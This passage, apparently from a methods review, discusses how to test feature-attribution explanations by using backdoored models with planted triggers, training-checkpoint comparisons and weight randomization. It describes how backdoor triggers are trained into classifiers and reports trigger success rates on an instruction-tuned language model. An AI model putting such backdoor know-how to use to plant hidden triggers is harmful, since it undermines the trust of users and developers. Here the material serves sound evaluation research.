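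He and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with other patterns and with more trigger pixels, up to 10% of the image, to see whether the choice of trigger affects the results. Integrated Gradients, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared and Occlusion still did best. They also tried adding several complete squares one after another instead of growing a single trigger. Those three methods, Kernel SHAP and LIME did well under both strategies. But accuracy on clean images fell to 87.82% with one of the two triggers made for this comparison, compared with 94.96% for the other, so they prefer to grow a single trigger.

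A fixed position can give an explanation method an advantage, and these checks don't address this problem. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, compared triggers in a fixed corner with triggers at random positions. They measured overlap, the area shared by the trigger and the region an explanation marks, divided by the total area the two cover. For 60-by-60-pixel squares on VGG16, an image classifier, Occlusion's overlap was 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the fixed grid along which Occlusion moves its patch. A trigger that lines up with the grid favors Occlusion, so a tester should choose a fixed position that is not aligned with it.

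The trigger's color matters for a similar reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this multiplier is largest for a white trigger and zero for a black one, so Integrated Gradients would give a black trigger no importance even if the model relied on nothing else. A white trigger therefore favors Integrated Gradients, and a tester should repeat PTT with a trigger of another color.

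An explanation could pass PTT by marking the brightest pixels and ignoring the model, since each step adds more white. The original model, before backdoor training, serves as a control. The tester gives it the same ten inputs and explains the same label. This model's probability for the label should hardly change, and the coverage should rise much less than it does for the backdoored model. If the two coverage curves look alike, the explanation depends on the image rather than the model.

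### Which parts of the trigger the model uses

Training only requires the model to respond to the complete trigger, so the model may rely on only part of it, such as one edge of the square. Lin and colleagues found evidence of this when they restored the original image's pixels in the region an explanation had marked. In one case with AlexNet, another image classifier, the explanation matched the trigger almost perfectly, yet the few trigger pixels that remained still produced the target label.

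PTT handles this problem better than a test that measures coverage once. Suppose a model uses only six of the 64 pixels in an 8 by 8 trigger, and the tester adds all six at the sixth step, which makes the probability jump. An explanation that marks only those six pixels reaches a coverage of 0.09, but that coverage also jumps at the sixth step, so its correlation is 1. An explanation that marks every white pixel as it appears ends with a coverage of 1.0 and a correlation of about 0.87. Unlike the final coverage, the correlation correctly ranks the first explanation higher.

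That result depends on the order in which the tester adds the pixels. If the six pixels are added one at a time over the whole series, both explanations have rising curves and the test can hardly distinguish them. Repeating the test with several random orders gives the tester more chances to see the model respond to some pixels and not to others. The tester can also remove small pieces from the complete trigger, one at a time, and record how far the probability falls. If removing a piece changes nothing, the piece may be irrelevant, or the rest of the trigger may be enough without it. Adding each piece alone to a clean image helps to separate these cases.

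### Partial triggers as unfamiliar inputs

He and colleagues describe the inputs of their trend tests as in-distribution because the training data include triggered examples. This is clearly true of inputs with the complete trigger, but nine of the ten inputs in PTT contain only part of it, and step 1 trains the model on whole triggers. The model was therefore never trained on 40% of a square, much as it was never trained on images with missing pixels.

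Adding part of a trigger changes the image much less than a deletion test does. A partial trigger on CIFAR-10 alters at most 16 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with about 102 when the tester deletes the top 10%. But small changes to a trigger can have a large effect on the model's response. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), moving the trigger by two or three pixels lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Changing the trigger's appearance also affected the response, as *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had reported.

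Part of a trigger can be much less effective than the whole on a language model. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the phrase "tell me seriously" as a trigger on film-review sentences. The full phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time, while "seriously" alone succeeded 20.94% of the time. Keeping more words of a longer trigger improved the success rate. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on image networks, which found partial triggers quite effective. When the trigger is a loop in source code, a piece of it may not be valid code, which makes the intermediate inputs even more unusual.

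A tester could remove the problem by including partial triggers in the training data. If 30% of the images with three tenths of the trigger carry the target label, 40% of those with four tenths, and so on, a well-trained model should learn to give that label probabilities near 0.3 and 0.4. The model curve would then rise evenly by design. This requires altering more of the training data, so the accuracy check on clean inputs becomes more important.

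### Sudden jumps in the probability

Without such training, the probability may stay near 0 for several steps, then jump to almost 1 and stay there. The jump will come early in image networks that respond to a small part of the trigger, and late in language models that respond only when most of the phrase is present.

The position of the jump limits the score that even a very good explanation can get. Suppose the probability is 0 for the first $m$ of the ten steps and 1 afterward, while an explanation marks each trigger pixel as it appears, so that coverage rises evenly from 0.1 to 1.0. With $q = m/10$, the correlation is

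$$r = \frac{5\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{2.87},$$

where 5 is the difference between the average step number after the jump and before it, and 2.87 is the standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 10. A jump halfway through the series gives 0.87. A jump after the first step or just before the last gives 0.52. The same explanation can thus look good on one model and mediocre on another, so a tester should compare explanation methods only on the same model and the same series.

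Because the model curve is flat after the jump, it also does not show which later pixels add to the evidence for the target label. Recording the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$ recovers some of this information. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 is barely visible on a probability curve, but it doubles the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. Adding smaller steps around the jump also helps. If the curve is still a single jump, the ten points provide little more than a comparison of inputs before and after it, and the tester should describe the result that way.

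### What trigger coverage leaves out

Trigger coverage is what information retrieval researchers call recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. It does not measure how much else the explanation marks. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that an explanation can get perfect recall by selecting every feature, so they also report precision, the share of selected features that are relevant.

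The usual 10% cut-off prevents an explanation from selecting everything, but it allows many more pixels than a small trigger contains. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size He and colleagues used for Tiny ImageNet, has 50,176 pixels, so the top 10% contains about 5,018, while the trigger has only 64. An explanation that marked a 70-by-70-pixel block in the lower right corner would have a coverage of 1.0, although the block is more than 75 times as large as the trigger.

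If an explanation marks $k$ of $n$ features and the trigger has $|t|$ features, then

$$\text{precision} = \text{coverage}\times\frac{|t|}{k},\qquad \text{coverage expected by chance} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

With a fixed cut-off, precision is coverage multiplied by a constant, so it shows how loose the cut-off is but ranks the methods in the same order as coverage does. To learn more, the tester has to repeat the calculation with a stricter cut-off. A natural choice is to mark as many features as the trigger contains, which makes coverage and precision equal, as Yang and colleagues note.

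| Image and cut-off | Pixels marked | Coverage expected by chance | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32, top 10% | 102 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 32 by 32, same size as trigger | 16 | 0.016 | 1.00 |
| 224 by 224, top 10% | 5,018 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 224 by 224, same size as trigger | 64 | 0.0013 | 1.00 |

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) warn in *Unpacking the Evaluators* that selecting the top-scoring features can bias comparisons with a known region. An alternative that needs no cut-off is to add up the absolute scores inside the trigger and divide by the total over the whole input. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) use a version of this measure, which they call mass accuracy, in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. However, many small scores spread over a large image can together outweigh a strong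 response to the trigger.

The chance level matters because the Pearson correlation ignores the height of the curves. On a 32 by 32 image, random marking hits between zero and three of the 16 trigger pixels most of the time. A curve that rises from one pixel to three, or from 0.06 to 0.19, can therefore be luck, yet it can correlate with the model curve as well as one that rises from 0.1 to 1.0. A PTT result should include the following figures for each explanation method:

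- the correlation;
- the coverage and precision with the complete trigger, at both cut-offs;
- the coverage expected by chance;
- the coverage of the trigger's location on the clean input, before any of the trigger is present.

The chance level for methods that mark compact regions should be computed from shifted copies of their own masks. A compact mask usually covers all of the trigger or none of it, so its coverage varies much more than that of randomly scattered pixels.

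### Tests that look for a planted feature once

Before PTT, most tests with planted features checked once whether the explanation found the complete feature. Lin and colleagues trained 36 image models with triggers of different sizes, colors, shapes and textures, and applied seven explanation methods to 100 test images. They drew a box around the region each explanation marked and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and recorded how often the model returned to the correct class.

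The two measures often disagreed. On a VGG16 model with triggers of different shapes in the corner, LIME's overlap was only 0.18, but restoring its boxes corrected the prediction every time. A box large enough to contain the trigger and a lot of background would produce both results. Like trigger coverage, the restoration rate is higher when the boxes contain the trigger and isn't lowered by any extra background they include.

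Yang and colleagues made the restoration gradual by replacing the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with those of the clean original, and increasing the share replaced step by step. This is a deletion test with an unusually good replacement value, since the clean image shows exactly what was there before the trigger. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the partly restored images may differ slightly from the training data. The explanation also still determines which pixels change, whereas PTT uses the same ten images for every explanation method.

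Zhou and colleagues gave the strongest guarantee that a model uses the planted feature by changing the labels as well as the inputs. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. Without the planted feature, no model's expected accuracy can exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the label is independent of the species. They then added a watermark, blur or other change to the images of one class only, so a model with high accuracy had to be using that change.

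They trained 100 such models, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the importance should have fallen within the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average.

A test on text shows why the chance level is needed. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which was only possible by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which the model computes for each word and researchers sometimes treat as importance scores. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than chance.

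The same study raises a difficulty for PTT. A model can use the absence of a feature as evidence, for instance by treating a missing watermark as a sign of the other class. In PTT, an explanation might therefore mark the empty corner at an early step because the missing trigger pixels count against the target label. The explanation would be faithful, but it would raise coverage before the probability has risen and so lower the correlation. Checking the signs of the scores helps, since pixels that count against the label should have negative scores.

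Tests that check for a planted feature only once also evaluate the model and the explanation method together, so a poor score can come from either. Baniecki and colleagues demonstrated this with chest X-rays that radiologists had annotated. They fine-tuned one network so that its Grad-CAM explanations fell inside the annotated regions, and another so that they fell outside. For one lung condition, the share of explanations that hit the region was 0.58 for the first network and 0.03 for the second, although both diagnosed the condition about equally well. PTT helps in such cases because its model curve shows whether the network responds to the trigger at all.

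The most important difference is how the tests treat an explanation that always marks the same place. A method that marked the lower right corner of every image would find the white square every time and pass a test that checks only once. In PTT, its coverage would be the same at all ten steps, so it would not correlate with the model curve. The same reasoning applies in EMBT, where the model is still learning its trigger. Neither PTT nor EMBT can establish that a method that finds a white square would also find the natural features a model relies on.

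## Comparing explanations across training checkpoints

PTT generates explanations for one finished model on ten versions of an input. The evolving-model-with-backdoor test (EMBT) and the evolving-model test (EMT) instead keep the input fixed and generate explanations at successive checkpoints. EMBT uses checkpoints from while the model learns a trigger, and EMT uses checkpoints from ordinary training.

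### Following a model as it learns the trigger

EMBT uses the same triggers as PTT and the same measure, trigger coverage. He and colleagues carry it out in these steps.

1. Take a clean, trained model, $M_0$, and train a backdoor into it as for PTT.
2. Save a checkpoint every $c$ epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so that $M_i$ is the model after $i \times c$ epochs.
3. Put the complete trigger on a test input, which then stays the same for the rest of the test.
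4. At every checkpoint, record the probability $P_i$ of the target label. This is the model curve.
5. Explain the target label at every checkpoint and compute the trigger coverage $s_i$ of the top 10% of features. This is the explanation curve.
6. Compute the Pearson correlation between $(P_0,\dots,P_n)$ and $(s_0,\dots,s_n)$.

In their example with a ResNet18, the correlation between coverage of the trigger and the probability was 0.979 for Saliency and 0.607 for LIME. But the coverage axis in their plot ends at 0.14, not far above the 0.10 expected by chance, so even at its highest coverage Saliency missed at least 86% of the trigger.

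One example is also weak evidence about a method in general. On CIFAR-10 as a whole, the order was reversed, with LIME scoring 0.642 and Saliency 0.375. LIME also scored higher on MNIST (0.848 against 0.745), while Saliency scored higher on Tiny ImageNet (0.849 against 0.681).

One clear advantage of EMBT over PTT is that the image never changes, so an explanation that just marks the brightest pixels has the same coverage at every checkpoint and can't correlate with anything.

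EMBT also avoids partial triggers, but it doesn't eliminate unfamiliar inputs. The clean model $M_0$ was trained on no triggered images and the first checkpoints on only a few, so He and colleagues' claim that the inputs are in-distribution is more convincing for later checkpoints.

### Other reasons for coverage to rise

Almost anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with a rising probability. For example, further training might make a network more sensitive to sharp edges in general. An explanation would then mark more of the white square whether or not the model used the square to predict the target label.

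To check for this, the tester can train a second copy of $M_0$ for just as long on the same data without any triggers, then explain the same triggered input at each of its checkpoints. If coverage also rises in the second copy, the backdoor is not the cause. A stricter test would use a series of checkpoints in which the model's reliance on a feature both rises and falls.

The model curve also has to vary enough for the comparison to be informative. When He and colleagues ran EMBT on their segmentation model, the probability of the target label stayed between 0.62 and 0.71, and the best of the ten methods, DeepLIFT, scored only 0.384. In PTT on the same task, the probability ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and DeepLIFT scored 0.906. The low EMBT scores are probably due more to the nearly flat model curve than to the explanations.

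Zhou and colleagues had already run a similar experiment on their bird classifiers. They compared each model's test accuracy at intermediate epochs with the share of importance that the explanation assigned to the altered part of the image. Because the labels were random, rising accuracy was good evidence that the model was relying more on the planted feature, so the share of importance should have risen too.

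SHAP showed the most consistent increase, on models trained with a watermark. For the other methods and planted features, the trend was very mild or noisy. A mild trend can still have a correlation near 1, so EMBT results, like PTT results, should include the coverage and the coverage expected by chance. For EMBT, the coverage should be given at the first and last checkpoints.

### Following ordinary training

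A model usually changes more early in training than later, and its explanations often do too. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives the example of a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes, using a sequence of numbers computed for each curve. After the first epoch, the network's average Saliency map was unstructured noise. By the fourth, it was smooth, with nearly opposite patterns for the two classes.

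EMT turns this expectation into a test. The tester saves checkpoints during training and records the loss $l_i$ and the set of important features $F_i$ at each one. The two curves consist of the changes between neighboring checkpoints:

$$\Delta L_i = |l_i - l_{i-1}|, \qquad \Delta F_i = 1 - \frac{|F_i \cap F_{i-1}|}{|F|}.$$

Here, $|F|$ is the number of important features, which is the same at every checkpoint. If 102 pixels are important each time and 51 of them stay the same, $\Delta F_i$ is 0.5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two series of changes. In an example with a ResNet50, He and colleagues obtained 0.814 for Saliency and 0.286 for Kernel SHAP, whose important features kept changing at about the same rate throughout training.

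Suppose a model has losses of 2.3, 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 at five checkpoints. The changes in loss are 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares these with the feature changes of four invented explanations.

| Series | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change | Correlation with loss changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Explanation A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
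| Explanation B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Explanation C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Explanation D | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Explanation A stabilizes as the loss does. Explanation B behaves like random marking, in which two selections of 10% of the features differ by about 0.90 on average. Its small fluctuations are unrelated to the loss.

Explanation C never changes, so its standard deviation is zero and computing the correlation would mean dividing by zero. Software often returns a missing value in this case and leaves it out when averaging over inputs. A method whose explanations don't depend on the model at all could then go undetected, so the tester should count undefined results and report them as failures.

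Explanation D gets a good score even though its features change more and more after the first step, because the first change is so large that it dominates the correlation. Without that change, the score drops from 0.84 to -0.96. He and colleagues normally start from a model with random weights, whose explanations may be little more than noise, so the first change can be large for many methods. They allow the series to start later, once training has become stable, and it is sensible to report the score both with and without the first step.

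The unit of the loss does not affect the correlation. In the ResNet50 example, the loss-change axis extends to 20,000, so the values are probably sums over many images rather than averages. He and colleagues don't specify which data the loss covers. A fixed set of images that the model does not train on is a good choice, because the training loss can keep falling while the model memorizes individual examples.

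### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

Any explanation computed from the model's weights will tend to converge as the weights converge. A high EMT score shows that this happened, but not that the explanation identified the right features.

Turning the Saliency map from every checkpoint upside down would leave the EMT score unchanged, even though the maps would then mark the wrong end of the image. Any two turned maps share exactly as many important pixels as the originals did, so every $\Delta F_i$ stays the same. Any other fixed rearrangement of the pixels would also preserve the score. EMBT would detect the error, because the turned maps would no longer mark the corner that contains the trigger.

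A faithful explanation can also score poorly on EMT. A model might recognize airplanes by the sky at one checkpoint and by their wings at the next, with almost the same loss. The explanation should change a lot between those checkpoints, but that change would lower its EMT score.

Another problem is that the loss is averaged over a whole dataset, while the explanation concerns one input. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so if the loss on one of them falls from 2.0 to 0.1, the average falls by only 0.00019. The model may now handle that image completely differently, but the model curve would barely change.

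One solution is to record the loss on the same input that the tester explains. This curve will be less smooth, and it gives little information if the model gets that input right from early in training. Another solution is to average the feature changes over several hundred inputs before computing the correlation, so that both curves describe the dataset. The score then measures the method's average behavior and no longer applies to any single explanation.

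*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) avoids the mismatch by comparing explanations from different checkpoints only when the checkpoints predict different classes for the same input. The more the explanations differ, the higher the score. A method whose explanations always change would do well on this score alone, so *COSE* combines it with a second score, which is high if the explanation stays the same when a flip or a change in brightness leaves the prediction unchanged. For flips, *COSE* reverses the flip on the explanation before comparing.

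This matches model to explanation better than EMT's average loss does, but a changed prediction is a crude signal. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the predicted class may change even though the model has hardly changed. If the model switches from relying on the sky to relying on the wings but still predicts "airplane", the switch would not count. The scores also don't measure whether the explanation marks the right pixels, which is EMT's main weakness too.

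EMT is therefore most useful for ruling methods out. A method whose explanations never change during training is not describing the model, and one whose explanations change as much at the end of training as at the beginning should be investigated further.

### Random variation between runs

An explanation can change between checkpoints even if the model doesn't. LIME, Kernel SHAP, and SmoothGrad and its variants use random samples, so two runs on the same checkpoint can give different scores. Saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and Occlusion involve no random choices in their usual form.

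The differences between runs can change which features rank highest. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one prediction of a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. The runs selected different sets of five features, and even the top three came in different orders. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a feature's score can also be positive in one run and negative in another. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives a credit application example in which two runs of SHAP on the same model and applicant highlighted different features. A lender that relied on these scores could give the same applicant different reasons depending on the run.

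*Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reports a Jaccard coefficient of 0.74 for the features that Kernel SHAP selected in 20 runs on one row of a dataset about beans, with 200 samples per run. The coefficient is the number of features that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If 0.74 is typical of two sets of equal size, the sets share about 85% of their features, and EMT would record a change of 0.15 for an unchanged model. Images have far more features than a row of a table, so the variation between runs could easily be greater.

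The control is to run the explanation method twice on every checkpoint, with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's random choices). If $F_i^a$ and $F_i^b$ are the important features from the two runs, the change due to chance is

$$N_i = 1 - \frac{|F_i^a \cap F_i^b|}{|F|}.$$

The tester then compares $N_i$, the change in important features between two runs on the same checkpoint, with $\Delta F_i$, the change between checkpoints. If $\Delta F_i$ is 0.88 and $N_i$ is 0.86, almost all of the measured change could be noise. If $N_i$ is instead 0.10, most of the change comes from the model.

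Noise raises small changes more than large ones, which narrows their range. Suppose explanation A from the table came from a noisy method, and only a tenth of the features it should share between checkpoints matched. Its changes would be 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 instead of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The correlation would still be 0.998, but the range would shrink from 0.60 to 0.06, and random errors of 0.02 or 0.03 could then hide the trend.

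Too few samples could explain Kernel SHAP's low score in the ResNet50 example, since its important features changed at a nearly constant rate. If so, the score would not show that its way of assigning importance is wrong. He and colleagues found that LIME's scores in the trend tests generally rose with the number of samples but improved little beyond 500. *S-LIME* also recommends more samples, but notes that it's hard to know how many are enough without repeated runs, which the control provides.

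Using the same seed at every checkpoint also reduces the noise, because LIME then tests the same altered versions of the input each time. But the result may depend on that particular set of versions, so it is better to repeat the whole series with several seeds, keeping the seed fixed within each series, and report how much the scores vary.

The choice of which checkpoints to compare can also affect how noisy a method looks. Daroya and colleagues compared each checkpoint's explanation with the final model's, and found that LIME's explanations became more similar to the final one as accuracy rose. In EMT, which compares neighboring checkpoints, LIME scored only 0.368 on CIFAR-10. Neighboring checkpoints may differ too little for the change to stand out from LIME's noise, while an early checkpoint differs much more from the final model. The two experiments also used different settings and similarity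 measures, which could also account for the gap.

Randomness in training can also make explanations disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats it as a separate cause of disagreement, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside. Running an explanation method twice on one series of checkpoints does not measure this effect. A tester who wants to compare methods in general should train at least one more series from a different starting point.

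### Choosing the checkpoints

He and colleagues used 5 to 11 models per test, at intervals from 50 batches to 20 epochs. A batch is the small group of examples the model processes before each weight update.

| Data | Models in EMBT | Interval in EMBT | Models in EMT | Interval in EMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 50 batches | 6 | 150 batches |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 20 epochs | 10 | 20 epochs |
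| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 1 epoch | 9 | 1 epoch |
| Segmentation | 7 | 5 epochs | 6 | 5 epochs |
| Film reviews | 6 | 1 epoch | 7 | 5 epochs |
| PDF files | 5 | 50 batches | 5 | 50 batches |
| Android programs | 5 | 1 epoch | 6 | 5 epochs |
| Source code | 5 | 4 epochs | 5 | 5 epochs |

They consider 5 to 10 checkpoints sufficient. But five models give EMT only four changes to correlate, which leaves any score very uncertain.

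The interval between checkpoints should match the speed at which the model learns. If the model learns the trigger during the first epoch and the tester saves a checkpoint every five epochs, the probability will be near 0 at $M_0$ and near 1 at every later checkpoint. The tester can then compare the model before and after it learned the backdoor, but not at the stages in between.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can also miss the most interesting changes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracks how the distribution of importance across parts of the prompt changed during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The largest changes came between checkpoints 1,000 and 2,000, early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. A series that began at 2,000 would have missed them. A smaller group of changes came between 8,000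 and 10,000.

A short trial run can show where to put the checkpoints. The tester trains the model once, records the probability or loss every 50 batches, and notes when it changes fastest. These measurements are quick because they don't involve any explanations. The tester then fixes the saving times, trains the model again with a different seed, and keeps every checkpoint from the second run.

### Replacing unusual checkpoints

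He and colleagues kept only some of the checkpoints, choosing their number and spacing partly so that the model curves would follow the trend the tests assume. When a model departed strongly from that trend, they replaced it with a neighboring one. On the source-code data, where the loss sometimes fluctuated sharply, they kept checkpoints whose loss was lower than the previous checkpoint's.

Their reason is that training can be unstable, and with so few points a single outlier can change the correlation a lot. They add that such outliers were rare. The filter depends only on the model and uses the same checkpoints for every explanation method, so it does not directly favor any of them.

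It can still make poor explanations look better. A temporary fall in the probability of the target label is useful because a faithful explanation should follow it, while one that merely changes with training time will not. Suppose the probability at five checkpoints is 0.05, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95. One explanation follows the fall at the fourth checkpoint, while the other's coverage rises evenly.

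| Explanation | Coverage at the five checkpoints | Correlation, all five | Correlation without the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rises with time | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The test clearly separates the two explanations when it uses all five checkpoints. Leaving out the fourth, an outlier, makes the curve smoother but also removes the best evidence for telling the explanations apart, and both then get very high scores.

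The tester should write down the rule for excluding checkpoints before running any explanations. A reasonable rule would exclude a checkpoint only if training has broken down, for instance if the loss is no longer a valid number or accuracy on clean data has fallen to the level of guessing. A rise in loss alone would not justify exclusion. The tester should also report how many checkpoints the rule excluded, and give the scores with and without them where the excluded models can still produce explanations.

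### Storage and computing time

A checkpoint usually takes four bytes of storage per parameter, so one copy of the ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, takes about 45 megabytes, and 11 copies take about 490. For a language model with seven billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one copy takes 14 gigabytes and 11 take 154. A tester who is short of space can run the explanations on each checkpoint as soon as it is ready and then delete the checkpoint, but cannot add further controls later.

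Computing time depends mostly on the explanation method. With 100 test inputs and 11 checkpoints, each method must produce 1,100 explanations. Saliency needs one forward and one backward pass per explanation. LIME with 500 samples needs 550,000 forward passes, and running it twice on every checkpoint doubles that to 1.1 million. Using fewer samples saves time but, according to *BayLIME* (2020), also makes repeated runs less consistent. He et al. left Occlusion out of their tests on Android programs, which can be up to 150,000 elements long, because it took too long.

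EMBT requires little extra training if the tester already plans to run PTT, since both tests need a model with a backdoor. Saving checkpoints while that model learns the trigger requires only extra storage. EMT needs no backdoor, but it does need checkpoints from the model's original training, and someone who has only the finished model usually doesn't have them. Training a new model from scratch would provide a full series of checkpoints, but the test results might not hold for the original model.

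## Randomizing or perturbing the model's weights by degrees

A tester who has only a finished model can make a series of models from it by randomly altering its weights, which requires no training. An explanation that describes the model should change as the weights do, at least once the alterations affect the predictions.

### Resetting the layers from the output downward

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were concerned that a heat map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no information about any network, yet its output looks much like the heat maps of some explanation methods.

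1. Explain one class for one image, using the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values and explain the same class for the same image again.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original one.

In a second version, they reset a single layer at a time and left the others intact, with much the same results.

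Their similarity measures included the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. They computed the rank correlation both with and without the scores' signs.

The Saliency and Grad-CAM explanations changed substantially as layers were randomized. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM explanations did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients, as Saliency does, but sets negative gradients to zero as it passes back through each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM result. An explanation that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help an engineer find out why the trained network made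 a mistake.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores remained high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, showed the same pattern.

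Multiplying the gradient by the input explains this result. Suppose every gradient has a size of 1 and a random sign, in both the trained and the random network. Each pixel's absolute score is then its brightness in both networks, so the absolute rank correlation is 1, while the signed correlation averages zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the explanation whatever the model's parameters are. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text, so anyone working with a language model has to repeat the test on it.

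Some of this persistence is correct. In a linear model with a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing whatever its weight is, so its score should stay at zero. A fairer comparison would use signed scores and only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations only with other explanations, so their test has no curve of the change in the model's output to compare with the change in the explanation. The test assumes that every reset changes the model enough for a faithful explanation to look different.

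### How an uninformative explanation can pass

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that low similarity is not always a good sign. A method that returned new random noise for every model would get one of the best possible scores, because its explanations would have almost no similarity to each other.

The part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two patches $A$ and $B$ shows why:

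$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and a $C_2$ of 0.0009, the formula gives 0.009 for two unrelated patches and 0.50 for two patches that share half their pattern, with a covariance of 0.025. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance can't be negative, unrelated patches give the lowest expected absolute SSIM.

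Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, an effect known as gradient shattering, so saliency may do well in the test partly because its heat maps are noisy. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can't separate the effect of the random weights from the noisiness of the method.

A tester can check for noise by first changing the weights so slightly that the output stays the same. If the similarity between the original and new explanations falls to 0.20 after this change, a similarity of 0.20 after a full reset is no evidence that the explanation depends on what the model learned.

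Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes labels compete for each pixel, which made Gradient × Input much more sensitive to random weights. But random weights also change which label wins a pixel, so we should expect lower similarity whether or not the trained model relies on the remaining pixels.

### What survives when the top layers are random

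Binder and colleagues also object that resetting the top layers leaves much of the network's activity unchanged. The model can be written as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the random upper part.

If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give that pixel a score near zero before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by resetting all layers above the twelfth. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each unit among the inputs that contributed. Facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish stood out before and after the reset, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

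Units with large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose every activation in group $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in group $S$, and the next layer's weights are random with a mean of zero. If the total contribution of $L$ is positive, the probability that $S$ contributes at least as much is no more than

$$P=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|L|}}\right).$$

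For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. If there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to 25%. So the regions that activate the lower layers most strongly will usually dominate the explanation even after the layers above are randomized.

In networks such as ResNets, skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output, so the model is approximately a sum, $A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$. Resetting the weights $\theta_R$ changes only $A$. When Binder and colleagues reset one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the raw scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP explanation hardly changed, which was correct because the model had hardly changed either. The original test would have counted this against LRP because it did not record the model's output.

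Binder and colleagues also compared the test with a deletion-based one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring blocks of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat Saliency, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three when the weights are random. The blocks were the same size for every method, so the scattered masks that distort other deletion tests are less of a concern. But the result does not rule out that Guided Backpropagation resembles an edge detector, because blurring removes edges and most classifiers need them. Running an edge detector through the same deletion test would help to check this.

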